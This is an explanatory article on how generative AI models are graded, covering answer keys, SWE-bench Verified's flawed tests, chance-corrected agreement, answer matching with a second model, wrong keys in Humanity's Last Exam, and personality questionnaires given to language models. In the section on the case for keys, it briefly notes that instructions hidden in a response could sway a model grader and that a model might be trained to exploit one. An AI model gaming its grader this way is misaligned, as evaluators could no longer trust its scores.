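# Grading generative AI models: answer keys, personality questionnaires and the scoring of open-ended outputs

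## Why some outputs cannot be graded from a list

Evaluating a generative AI model means measuring how well it does what people ask of it. A generative model composes its output (an essay, a proof, a program, a picture) in response to an instruction, called the prompt. The best known are large language models, which produce text and computer code. Developers, buyers and regulators often compare models using benchmarks, each of which has a fixed set of test items and a rule for turning a model's responses into a score.

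The simplest such rule is an answer key, a list of correct answers that the test's makers fix before they see any response. A key works well for a spam filter, whose only possible outputs are "spam" and "not spam", and for a multiple-choice examination. It works much less well for open-ended outputs, which the model composes freely, because a model can write a good response that isn't on the list, and sometimes one that nobody knew before.

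### Four prompts

An answer key fails for a different reason on each of these four tasks for a model: naming the author of the novel *Middlemarch*, fixing a bug in a program, solving a mathematics problem that nobody has solved, and writing a letter of condolence to a family whose father has died in hospital.

The question about *Middlemarch* has one correct answer, which can be worded in many ways. "George Eliot" is right, and so are "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name, and "It's by George Eliot, I think". A program that compares each response, character by character, with the entry "George Eliot" would mark the last two wrong. This is a minor problem because a reader who knows the answer will usually recognise it in different words.

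A software bug can have many correct fixes that are not paraphrases of one another. Two engineers can repair the same bug with different code in different files. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model passes an item if its fix passes tests hidden from the model. One of the bug reports is about a diagram-drawing tool that ignores Python's type hints. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails, even though the name does not appear in the bug report.

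OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each item. In 49 of the items (35.5%), the tests enforced specific implementation details. The auditors looked only at items that had given a model trouble, so that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Still, the benchmark has 500 items, so at least about a tenth of them have this problem.

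An answer key for an unsolved problem can only be an educated guess, which may be wrong. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. An answer key written a month earlier would have had to rely on expert opinion, and a grader using it would have marked the right answer wrong.

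The condolence letter can be written well in many ways, but people also do not agree on what makes one good. The protocol of a randomised trial in intensive care units, *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families*, instructed doctors to write a letter by hand within 24 hours of the death. The letter had to recognise the death and name the deceased, say something about the deceased, recognise the family member, offer help and express sympathy. These five points are in effect a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking. According to *Implementation and Delivery of a Comprehensive Bereavement Program in Pediatric Palliative Oncology*, which reviews the evidence on such letters, the letter alone did not reduce the relatives' grief symptoms and may have worsened them. The same paper cites another study, of families of adult cancer patients, in which a letter that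 also offered a consultation did reduce grief symptoms.

A letter to a grieving family can meet experts' criteria and still fail to help the person who reads it. The grader has to decide whether to judge the letter by those criteria, by the family's opinion of it, or by the family's grief six months later. An answer key cannot settle that choice, and graders who agree on it may still disagree about a particular letter.

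### The acceptable set

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading formally. Let Q be a prompt and S the set of all finite outputs a model could produce. The acceptable set A(Q) is the subset of S containing every output that would be right or good for Q, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The grader has to decide whether a given response R belongs to A(Q).

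An answer key replaces A(Q) with a short list, K(Q), and the grader checks whether R is on the list. If A(Q) has exactly one member and the key contains it, checking K(Q) always gives the same result as checking A(Q). Otherwise, the grader can make two errors. It can reject a good response that belongs to A(Q) but is missing from K(Q). It can also accept a wrong response because K(Q) contains an entry from outside A(Q), as a key based on the old belief about unit distances would have done.

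The four prompts look quite different in this notation. For *Middlemarch*, K(Q) needs only a rule that treats paraphrases as equal. For the bug, no list of repairs would be long enough. For the unit distance problem, nobody could have written down a member of A(Q) before the proof existed, but mathematicians could recognise one, and a group of them outside the company checked the proof. A key could now contain the entry "the conjecture is false", but it could not contain every valid proof.

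The notation A(Q) may not apply to the letter. Chandak and colleagues assume that every response is definitely correct or incorrect, and A(Q) is a definite set only under that assumption. If readers disagree about which letters are acceptable, each reader i has a separate set A_i(Q), and somebody must decide whose set counts or how to combine them. Quality also comes in degrees, so a grader who wants to say that one letter is better than another needs a scale or a ranking, which set membership doesn't provide.

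A grader can handle a large set of acceptable outputs if it can test whether an output belongs to the set without consulting a list. The prompt "generate an odd number", an example from the same paper, has infinitely many right answers, and a grader can check any of them by dividing by two. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle, comparison with one stored graph would reject nearly every correct response, but a short program can look for the cycle directly.

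### Objective marking and subjective choices

People often describe tests with answer keys as objective. Chandak and colleagues recount that Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays. The word is accurate for the marking procedure, because two clerks or a computer using the same key will give the same paper the same score.

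The work that comes before the marking depends on judgement. Somebody chose the questions and decided which answers were right, and a careful person could have made either decision differently. One item in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a report of a single fault in a function that computes modular roots. The programmers who fixed that fault had repaired two others in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often repaired the reported fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The marking is objective, because a computer runs the tests the same way each time, but someone made a mistake in deciding what to test.

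### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists met these problems long before AI researchers did, and evaluators now borrow their vocabulary. A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as medical skill or, in a personality inventory, agreeableness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Evaluators can only infer it from responses to test items.

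Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different graders, give the same score. Validity is the extent to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) notes that when language models do the scoring, repeated runs of one model and comparisons between models both provide evidence on reliability. Two models may rank responses in much the same order even though one marks more severely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, since a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

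The benchmark BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, shows how a test can be reliable but invalid. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage contains no information about strength. Marking only involves comparing answers with a key, so anyone who marks the same responses will get the same accuracy score. But a model might choose "John" because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons poorly about what a passage implies, and the score would be the same in both cases.

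In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion by ranking 53 models on BBQ accuracy and comparing the result with rankings from other benchmarks. If BBQ accuracy measures bias, its ranking should resemble the rankings from other bias benchmarks more than those from reasoning benchmarks. Instead, its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks were stronger by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

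This evidence is good but not decisive. Benchmarks labelled "bias" often correlate weakly with one another, so a low correlation with the group could mean that "bias" covers several distinct things. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's score on many benchmarks at once. However, the wording of the items supports the same conclusion as the correlations. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

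### Agreement beyond chance

Where no key exists, people or programs have to judge the responses, and their agreement becomes the main evidence of reliability. The percentage of responses on which two graders agree is a poor measure of reliability because much of that agreement can be due to chance. Suppose two graders each mark 80 of the same 100 responses correct. They agree on 84 responses, calling 72 correct and 12 incorrect. If each had instead marked 80% of the responses correct at random, both would be expected to say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of responses and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

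Chance-corrected agreement removes this luck. One common version is Scott's pi, which takes the observed agreement P_o and the agreement expected by chance P_e:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, which leaves 32 percentage points that could come from the graders seeing the same things in the responses. They reached 16 of those points, or half, so pi is 0.5. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. When the graders mark at different rates, p and q, the formula uses their average, m = (p + q)/2, and the agreement expected by chance is P_e = m² + (1 − m)².

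Chandak and colleagues give two cases in which raw agreement misleads. In the first, a model answers 70% of questions correctly, so a grader who marks everything "correct" agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but Scott's pi is about −0.18. In the second, a grader can judge 60% of responses and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, so raw agreement is 80%. If half of all responses are correct and the grader marks half of all responses correct, chance agreement (P_e) is 0.5 and pi is 0.6. The better-known Cohen's kappa is similar but calculates chance agreement from each grader's separate marking rate. Chandak and colleagues avoid it because, for a given level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' rates move apart.

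The correction is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 language models as graders, found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Even a high pi does not measure validity, since two graders who both reward long answers will agree closely with each other.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that benchmarks are structured like psychological tests but lack the theory of validity that psychologists developed for theirs. Language-model researchers know the statistical requirements well, such as a large and representative set of items, but they often read a score simply as performance on the task.

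*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on practice. The team searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model removed those that plainly did not introduce a relevant benchmark. Experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, one of 29 expert reviewers answered 21 questions about the phenomenon it measures, the task, the metric (the scoring rule) and the claims. For example, GSM8K measures multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

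Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness", that have many possible definitions or no clear one. Two benchmarks of "harmlessness" may therefore measure different things, although a benchmark can still be useful when its definition is contested.

Exact matching was by far the most common metric, used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and for all of it in 40.7%. Language models acted as graders in 17.1% and people gave ratings in 13.0%, yet 46.4% of the benchmarks asked for free responses on at least some items. Human and model graders together could have covered at most 30.1% of the benchmarks, so at least 16% must have collected free responses and scored them with neither. Some of these will have had sound alternatives, such as running the code that a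 model wrote. Exact matching is also a reasonable choice for a sum with one numerical answer, so a benchmark that used it did not necessarily make a mistake.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 200 independent items, a model with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model may well be due to chance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

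The review's own coding was moderately reliable for experts with a shared codebook. Second reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their chance-corrected agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that a guessing coder would pick each category equally often. The disagreement probably matters more for judging whether a definition is contested than for recording the choice of metric, which a coder can usually read straight from the article. The review's sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and anything published after 2024.

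## Multiple-choice questions and reference answers

A multiple-choice item has a question, a short list of options and a key that records the letter of the right option. A language model writes text, so the evaluator has to extract a letter from that text before comparing it with the key, and different methods of extracting it give different scores.

### Getting a letter out of a response

Evaluators used to read a model's answer letter from its probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator ended the prompt with "Answer:" and checked which of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability. This works badly for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For these models, evaluators usually write an extraction rule, a search pattern that looks for a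 phrase like "the answer is C".

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five extraction rules on five reasoning models answering questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in many subjects. The models' ranking depended on the rule. Under one strict rule, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher than larger models from the same family, with 14 and 32 billion. Jo and colleagues then gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and let it write a short final answer. Scores rose by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over the best extraction rule for each model, and the 32-billion model moved into first place.

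The layout of the options can also affect a model's accuracy. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that accept both images and text. They combined four ways of labelling the options (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the labels and three ways of separating the options into 48 layouts with the same meaning. In the worst case, one model ranked second to last under one layout and first under another, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 percentage points. Part of the cause is the software that splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model is supposed to output, never appears in the prompt. The accuracy of newer models also varies with layout, but much less. On one of the datasets, GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6%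 to 71.8%.

An evaluator can deal with both problems by choosing one layout and one extraction rule and publishing them. Anyone can then reproduce the score, although another reasonable choice might have changed the models' ranking.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice prompt contains the right answer, whatever its layout or the rule used to extract the model's answer. A model that receives a question Q, a right answer a and wrong answers w₁ to wₙ only has to tell a apart from the others. Chandak and colleagues call this a discriminative task, in contrast to the generative task of producing an answer from Q alone.

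Choosing the right option is easier than verifying an answer. Someone who could always verify whether an answer is right could solve any multiple-choice item by testing each option in turn. But someone who could always pick the best option might still be unable to verify an answer presented on its own, because picking relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right.

The list of options can help a model catch a mistake, as in one chemistry item from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The problem is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, the model Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, the entropy gained by the gas alone. None of the ten options is 2.89, so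 the list would expose this mistake in the multiple-choice version. Chandak and colleagues observed that when a model's answer is not among the options, it typically tries again or works through the options one at a time.

The same item has a cruder flaw. Nine of the ten options end in "J/K", while the correct one is 0, with no unit. A test-taker who knew no chemistry and had not read the question might well choose it because it looks different from the rest.

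To find out how common such clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training items where these existed and otherwise on a random half of the test, then scored it on items not used in training. The last column of the table estimates the share of items that the model could solve from the options, assuming it guessed on the rest. It uses a standard correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

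| Benchmark | Chance | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options per question from four to ten, which should make guessing harder. The score from the options alone, without the question, went up slightly even though the chance level fell from 25% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers, and these seem to differ from the human-written right answers in ways that a classifier can learn.

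Two attempts to fix older benchmarks also worked poorly. Picking the odd one out among the options gave high accuracy on the original TruthfulQA, so a second version has only one wrong option per question. The trained model's score of 83% was on this second version. GoldenSwag is a cleaner subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Without extra training, models given the options but not the question did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. After training, however, the model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

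These results show that such clues exist, so a score of 41% on MMLU-Pro would not by itself be evidence that a model can answer the questions. They don't show that the models on a leaderboard use the clues. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the options alone, and a model that can read the question may well ignore the clues. Kelly, who introduced the multiple-choice format, later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

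### Counting shared words

If a question has no answer options, the model writes a free response, and the evaluator has to compare it with a reference answer, one known good answer to the question. For a long time, evaluators usually did this by counting the words the two texts shared.

Researchers at IBM proposed the best-known score of this kind, BLEU, in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU calculates what fraction of the response's single words also occur in a reference translation, and does the same for its runs of two, three and four words. It then averages these fractions and lowers the score of responses that are too short. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, a similar family of scores for summaries, in 2004. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has L words, the response r words and the reference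 k words, the score is usually 2L / (r + k).

Suppose the reference answer is "The medicine lowers blood pressure", and one model correctly writes "Blood pressure falls when patients take the drug". The longest sequence of words it shares with the reference is "blood pressure", so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 2 / (8 + 5) = 0.31. A second model writes the opposite, "The medicine raises blood pressure". This response shares four words with the reference, in order, and scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80. BLEU, restricted to single words and pairs because the sentences are short, gives 0.23 to the correct response and 0.63 to the wrong one.

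BLEU's inventors designed it to score whole collections of translated text, with several reference translations for each sentence. Some accidents of wording cancel out over a large collection, but that doesn't help an evaluator judge whether a single answer is right. Chandak and colleagues, who review this literature, report that scores based on shared words agree only weakly with human judgement.

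### Answer matching

In answer matching, the model under test answers the question without seeing the options. A second language model, the matcher, then receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference.

The matcher does not need to be able to answer the question. Often it only has to recognise a paraphrase or equivalent quantities, such as 0.5 kg and 500 g. Grading is harder for a model without a reference answer, because it must determine whether the response is correct.

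Chandak and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can check them reliably, and the team treated its results as the truth. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the program, measured by Scott's pi, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

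| Method | How it works | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The evaluator takes the option whose text the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The model sees all the options and picks one | 0.26 |
| Option by option | The model sees one option at a time, and must accept the right one and reject all the others | 0.43 |
| Grader without a reference | DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) decides whether the free response is right | 0.72 |
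| Answer matching, small matcher | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) compares the free response with the reference | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, large matcher | DeepSeek v3 compares the free response with the reference | 0.98 |

With the reference answer in hand, a model about 400 times smaller than DeepSeek v3 graded much better than DeepSeek v3 did without it.

The option-by-option method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, very close to the 52% that answer matching gave. But when about half of the responses are right, a pi of 0.43 means that the method disagrees with the truth on roughly 28% of the problems. The averages were close because the wrong responses it marked as right roughly offset the right responses it marked as wrong, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have overrated the method.

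The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first three methods. A matcher grades the same response that the checking program graded, but in the multiple-choice test the model attempts the problem again. If the model solves a problem only some of the time, the two attempts can differ, which would lower the agreement even if the format were harmless. This can't explain the whole gap, because random variation would produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the disagreements the multiple-choice test counted a problem as solved when the free response was wrong.

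### Tests against human graders

Mathematical answers are easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues repeated the test on two benchmarks whose answers are often in words, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) answered the questions without seeing the answer options. Each model received a different 200 questions from MMLU-Pro and all of GPQA-Diamond, for a total of about 800 responses per benchmark.

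Two members of the team graded the responses against the reference answers. They used web searches and calculators, and accepted numerical answers with an error of up to 1%. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one right answer. The analysis included only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both conditions.

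The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Graders without a reference agreed less with the humans, and multiple choice agreed even less. In over 80% of its mistakes, the strongest grader without a reference accepted a response that the humans had rejected.

These results are strong evidence that a language model can compare responses with reference answers. They are weaker evidence that the reference answers are right, because the humans relied on the same ones as the matcher. If a reference answer is wrong, both will give the same wrong grade.

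The choice of method also changed the ranking of 17 models. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, some commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to produce their own answers. Several models with publicly available weights moved down, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune commercial models for conversation, where nobody supplies options. The method also seems to affect rankings with images, where Rosenthal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings.

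Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% without the options, and the best of the 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 60%. Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs benchmarks on new models, dropped GPQA-Diamond from its main index because the leading models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. Removing the options from an old benchmark can make it useful again, but perhaps only for a short time.

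### Rigid formats and a cheap matcher

Many evaluators still avoid using a language model to compare answers. They ask the model under test to end its response in a fixed form, such as "Final answer: 42", and a program extracts the text after the colon. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this method across 36 models and 15 benchmarks.

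Scoring can fail when the program extracts the answer from a response or when it compares that answer with the reference. Extraction was a problem for Llama-3 70B, which did not follow the required format in over 60% of its responses to mathematics problems. The whole procedure made its measured accuracy 30 points too low. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly when it had to find answers in a passage of text, but its answers tended to be longer than the reference answers. The program compared the two using ROUGE-L and marked so many right answers wrong that the model lost 29 points.

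The ranking changed because some models lost more points than others. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points and fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B lost none and rose six places. Following format instructions is a useful skill, and an evaluator may want to test it, but a mathematics score that depends so heavily on it is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

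Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a matcher with only 210 million parameters. It is an encoder, a type of model that classifies text but does not write it. They trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a label of "correct" or "incorrect". A larger language model, Nemotron-Super, assigned the labels. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 judgements agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time.

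| Type of question | Fixed format and extraction rule | Trained matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as Nemotron-Super. The matcher takes about a fifth of a second per response on an ordinary laptop processor, and it did about as well as general-purpose language models up to 70 times its size. Using it only when the extraction rule finds nothing takes less computation but recovers fairly little (75.2% on the passage questions, for example), because many errors occur after extraction has succeeded.

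The matcher had an advantage over the general-purpose models in this comparison because it was trained on Nemotron-Super's labels and the test measured agreement with that model's labels, so it could learn how Nemotron-Super tends to label borderline cases. The figures are also raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Neither point affects the main finding about extraction rules, since the human check showed that the labels were nearly always right. The benchmarks were all in English and had answers that were clearly right or wrong.

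### When the key is wrong

Every method so far relies on a correct reference answer. This can be hard to ensure, as the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam shows. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions at the frontier of academic knowledge. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

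FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, became suspicious of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and audited them in 2025 using AI and human experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI then ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

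The two figures differ partly because it is hard to define a wrong answer in the key at this level. A published paper that contradicts an answer may be mistaken, and experts disagree about some of the questions. Even the lower figure is large. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 82%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

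The way the organisers selected questions probably made matters worse. They wanted questions that were too hard for the AI models of the time, so they rejected those that the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter removes 760 of the sound questions and leaves 190, but it removes almost none of the faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240). Any benchmark that keeps only the questions that good models get "wrong" will increase its share of faulty questions in the same way.

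The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions revised with help from research communities. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis grades the responses by answer matching, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the matcher with the official grading prompt.

In January 2025, the best model scored about 8% on the original exam. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score in tests by Artificial Analysis, at 55.5%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index.

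Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The company's version of the original exam had 2,158 questions, all text only, while 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. To measure how much the faulty answers affected scores, an evaluator would have to compare one model's scores on the same questions before and after the corrections.

### The case for keys

Answer keys are still used after a century of criticism, partly because they make grading cheap. Once the key exists, a program can mark a million multiple-choice answers in seconds, and nobody has to pay experts to read responses.

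This advantage over answer matching is smaller than it looks, because most of the cost of an evaluation comes from running the model under test. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when a question includes answer options, since they often solve the problem first, then go through the list. For the 17 models they compared, answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, and with some matchers it cost less. An answer key is still far cheaper than human graders.

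Grading with a key is also repeatable, provided that everyone uses the same extraction rule. A matcher adds another component that can change. If it is a commercial model, the company may withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation exactly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading of Humanity's Last Exam and several other benchmarks in August 2026, scores rose slightly even though the models had not changed. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by using a matcher with public weights, which anyone can store and run again. Chandak and colleagues found that replacing one matcher with another did not significantly change the ranking, and they saw no sign that matchers favoured their own responses.

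The strongest argument for an answer key is that there is no grader to persuade. A confident tone or instructions hidden in the response have no effect on a program that only compares two letters. A matcher reads the whole answer and might accept one that is vague or lists several possibilities. The danger is greatest when developers train a model to get high scores from a particular matcher. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this weakness, but they recommend publishing multiple-choice results as well, so that a model that does well only under answer matching will attract suspicion.

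### Questions with one inferable answer

Answer matching works only if a knowledgeable person could infer the expected answer from the question alone. Many multiple-choice questions don't meet this condition, because the reader needs the options to know what kind of answer the examiner wants. The most obvious example is "Which of the following options is correct?", but the problem is often subtler.

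A biology item in MMLU-Pro asks which components typically found in eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals and plants, are missing from bacteria. The key is the longest option, which lists the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle apparatus, Golgi apparatus, mitochondria and endoplasmic reticulum. But bacteria generally lack lysosomes and peroxisomes too, and both appear in options that the key counts as wrong. If a model saw the question without the options and answered "lysosomes and peroxisomes", it would be right, but a matcher comparing its answer with the reference would reject it.

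Many multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for use without their options. After a language model had removed those that obviously needed them, human graders still rejected 307 of the 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 72 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. The remaining questions were not a representative sample. Questions with numerical answers tended to pass, while the numbers of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply. A benchmark converted in this way therefore measures a narrower range of knowledge than the original.

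New benchmarks can use suitable questions from the start. SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, asked its question writers for questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. If a question has a few right answers, the key can list them all, and the matcher can compare the response with each.

For many tasks that people give language models, no such list could be complete. Chandak and colleagues say that matching is unsuitable for translation, summarisation, programming and theorem proving. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have no step in common, so comparing a new proof with a stored one is a poor test of whether the new one is valid.

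## Personality questionnaires given to language models

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so it can't have the answer-key errors found in Humanity's Last Exam. People rate statements about themselves in what psychologists call a self-report questionnaire, and the result describes them rather than grades them. In recent years researchers have given such questionnaires to language models, hoping to learn whether one model is more agreeable, cautious or impulsive than another.

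Collecting a few hundred questionnaire ratings takes little computing time, and nobody has to read long responses. The method also has a theoretical rationale. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that language models acquire something like psychological traits from the many people who wrote their training text, and that these traits may influence what the models later write. If so, a questionnaire could be a quick diagnostic tool, provided that its scores predict what a model does in ordinary use.

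### From ratings to trait scores

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a model of human personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. A Big Five inventory is a list of statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each item, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, its successor the BFI-2 has 60, and the IPIP-NEO has 300, or 60 for each trait.

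Some items describe the opposite end of a trait. Agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against extraversion, so the scorer replaces the rating s with 6 − s, which turns a 5 into a 1. The trait score is the sum or mean of the ratings after this step. A score of 3.4 for extraversion means little by itself, so psychologists compare it with norms, the scores of a large sample of people from the test's intended population.

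They also check that the items belonging to one trait vary together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies more than that, and alpha rises toward 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 or more as acceptable.

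Alpha also rises with the length of the scale. When all k items have the same variance and an average correlation of r with one another, the formula becomes α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.2, 12 items give an alpha of 0.75 and 60 items give 0.94. A long questionnaire can therefore have a very high alpha even when its items are fairly weakly correlated.

A high alpha for each trait still doesn't show that there are five traits. For that, psychologists use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among all the items. In the simplest version, the rating X of item i depends on one factor ξ:

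X_i = b_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here b_i is the item's baseline, ε_i is noise, and the loading λ_i measures how strongly the factor affects the rating. In human samples, the extraversion items load mainly on one factor, the agreeableness items on another, and so on. Reversed items load on the same factor as the trait's other items, but with the opposite sign.

Alpha and factor analysis both require a sample of respondents who differ from one another, and it isn't obvious what should count as such a sample for language models. A model asked the same question repeatedly may give the same rating every time, which leaves no variance to analyse. Some researchers create variety by telling one model to play many different people. Others treat each model as one respondent and compare a few dozen models. An alpha of 0.9 describes how consistently a model plays its roles if it comes from the first method,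 and differences between models if it comes from the second. Neither result shows how a particular model behaves when it hasn't been given a role.

### Agreement bias

Suppose a model rates both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" 4 out of 5. The scorer reverses the second rating to 2, so the mean is 3, the middle of the scale. The model's habit of agreeing with any statement has produced two contradictory answers and a score that suggests average extraversion.

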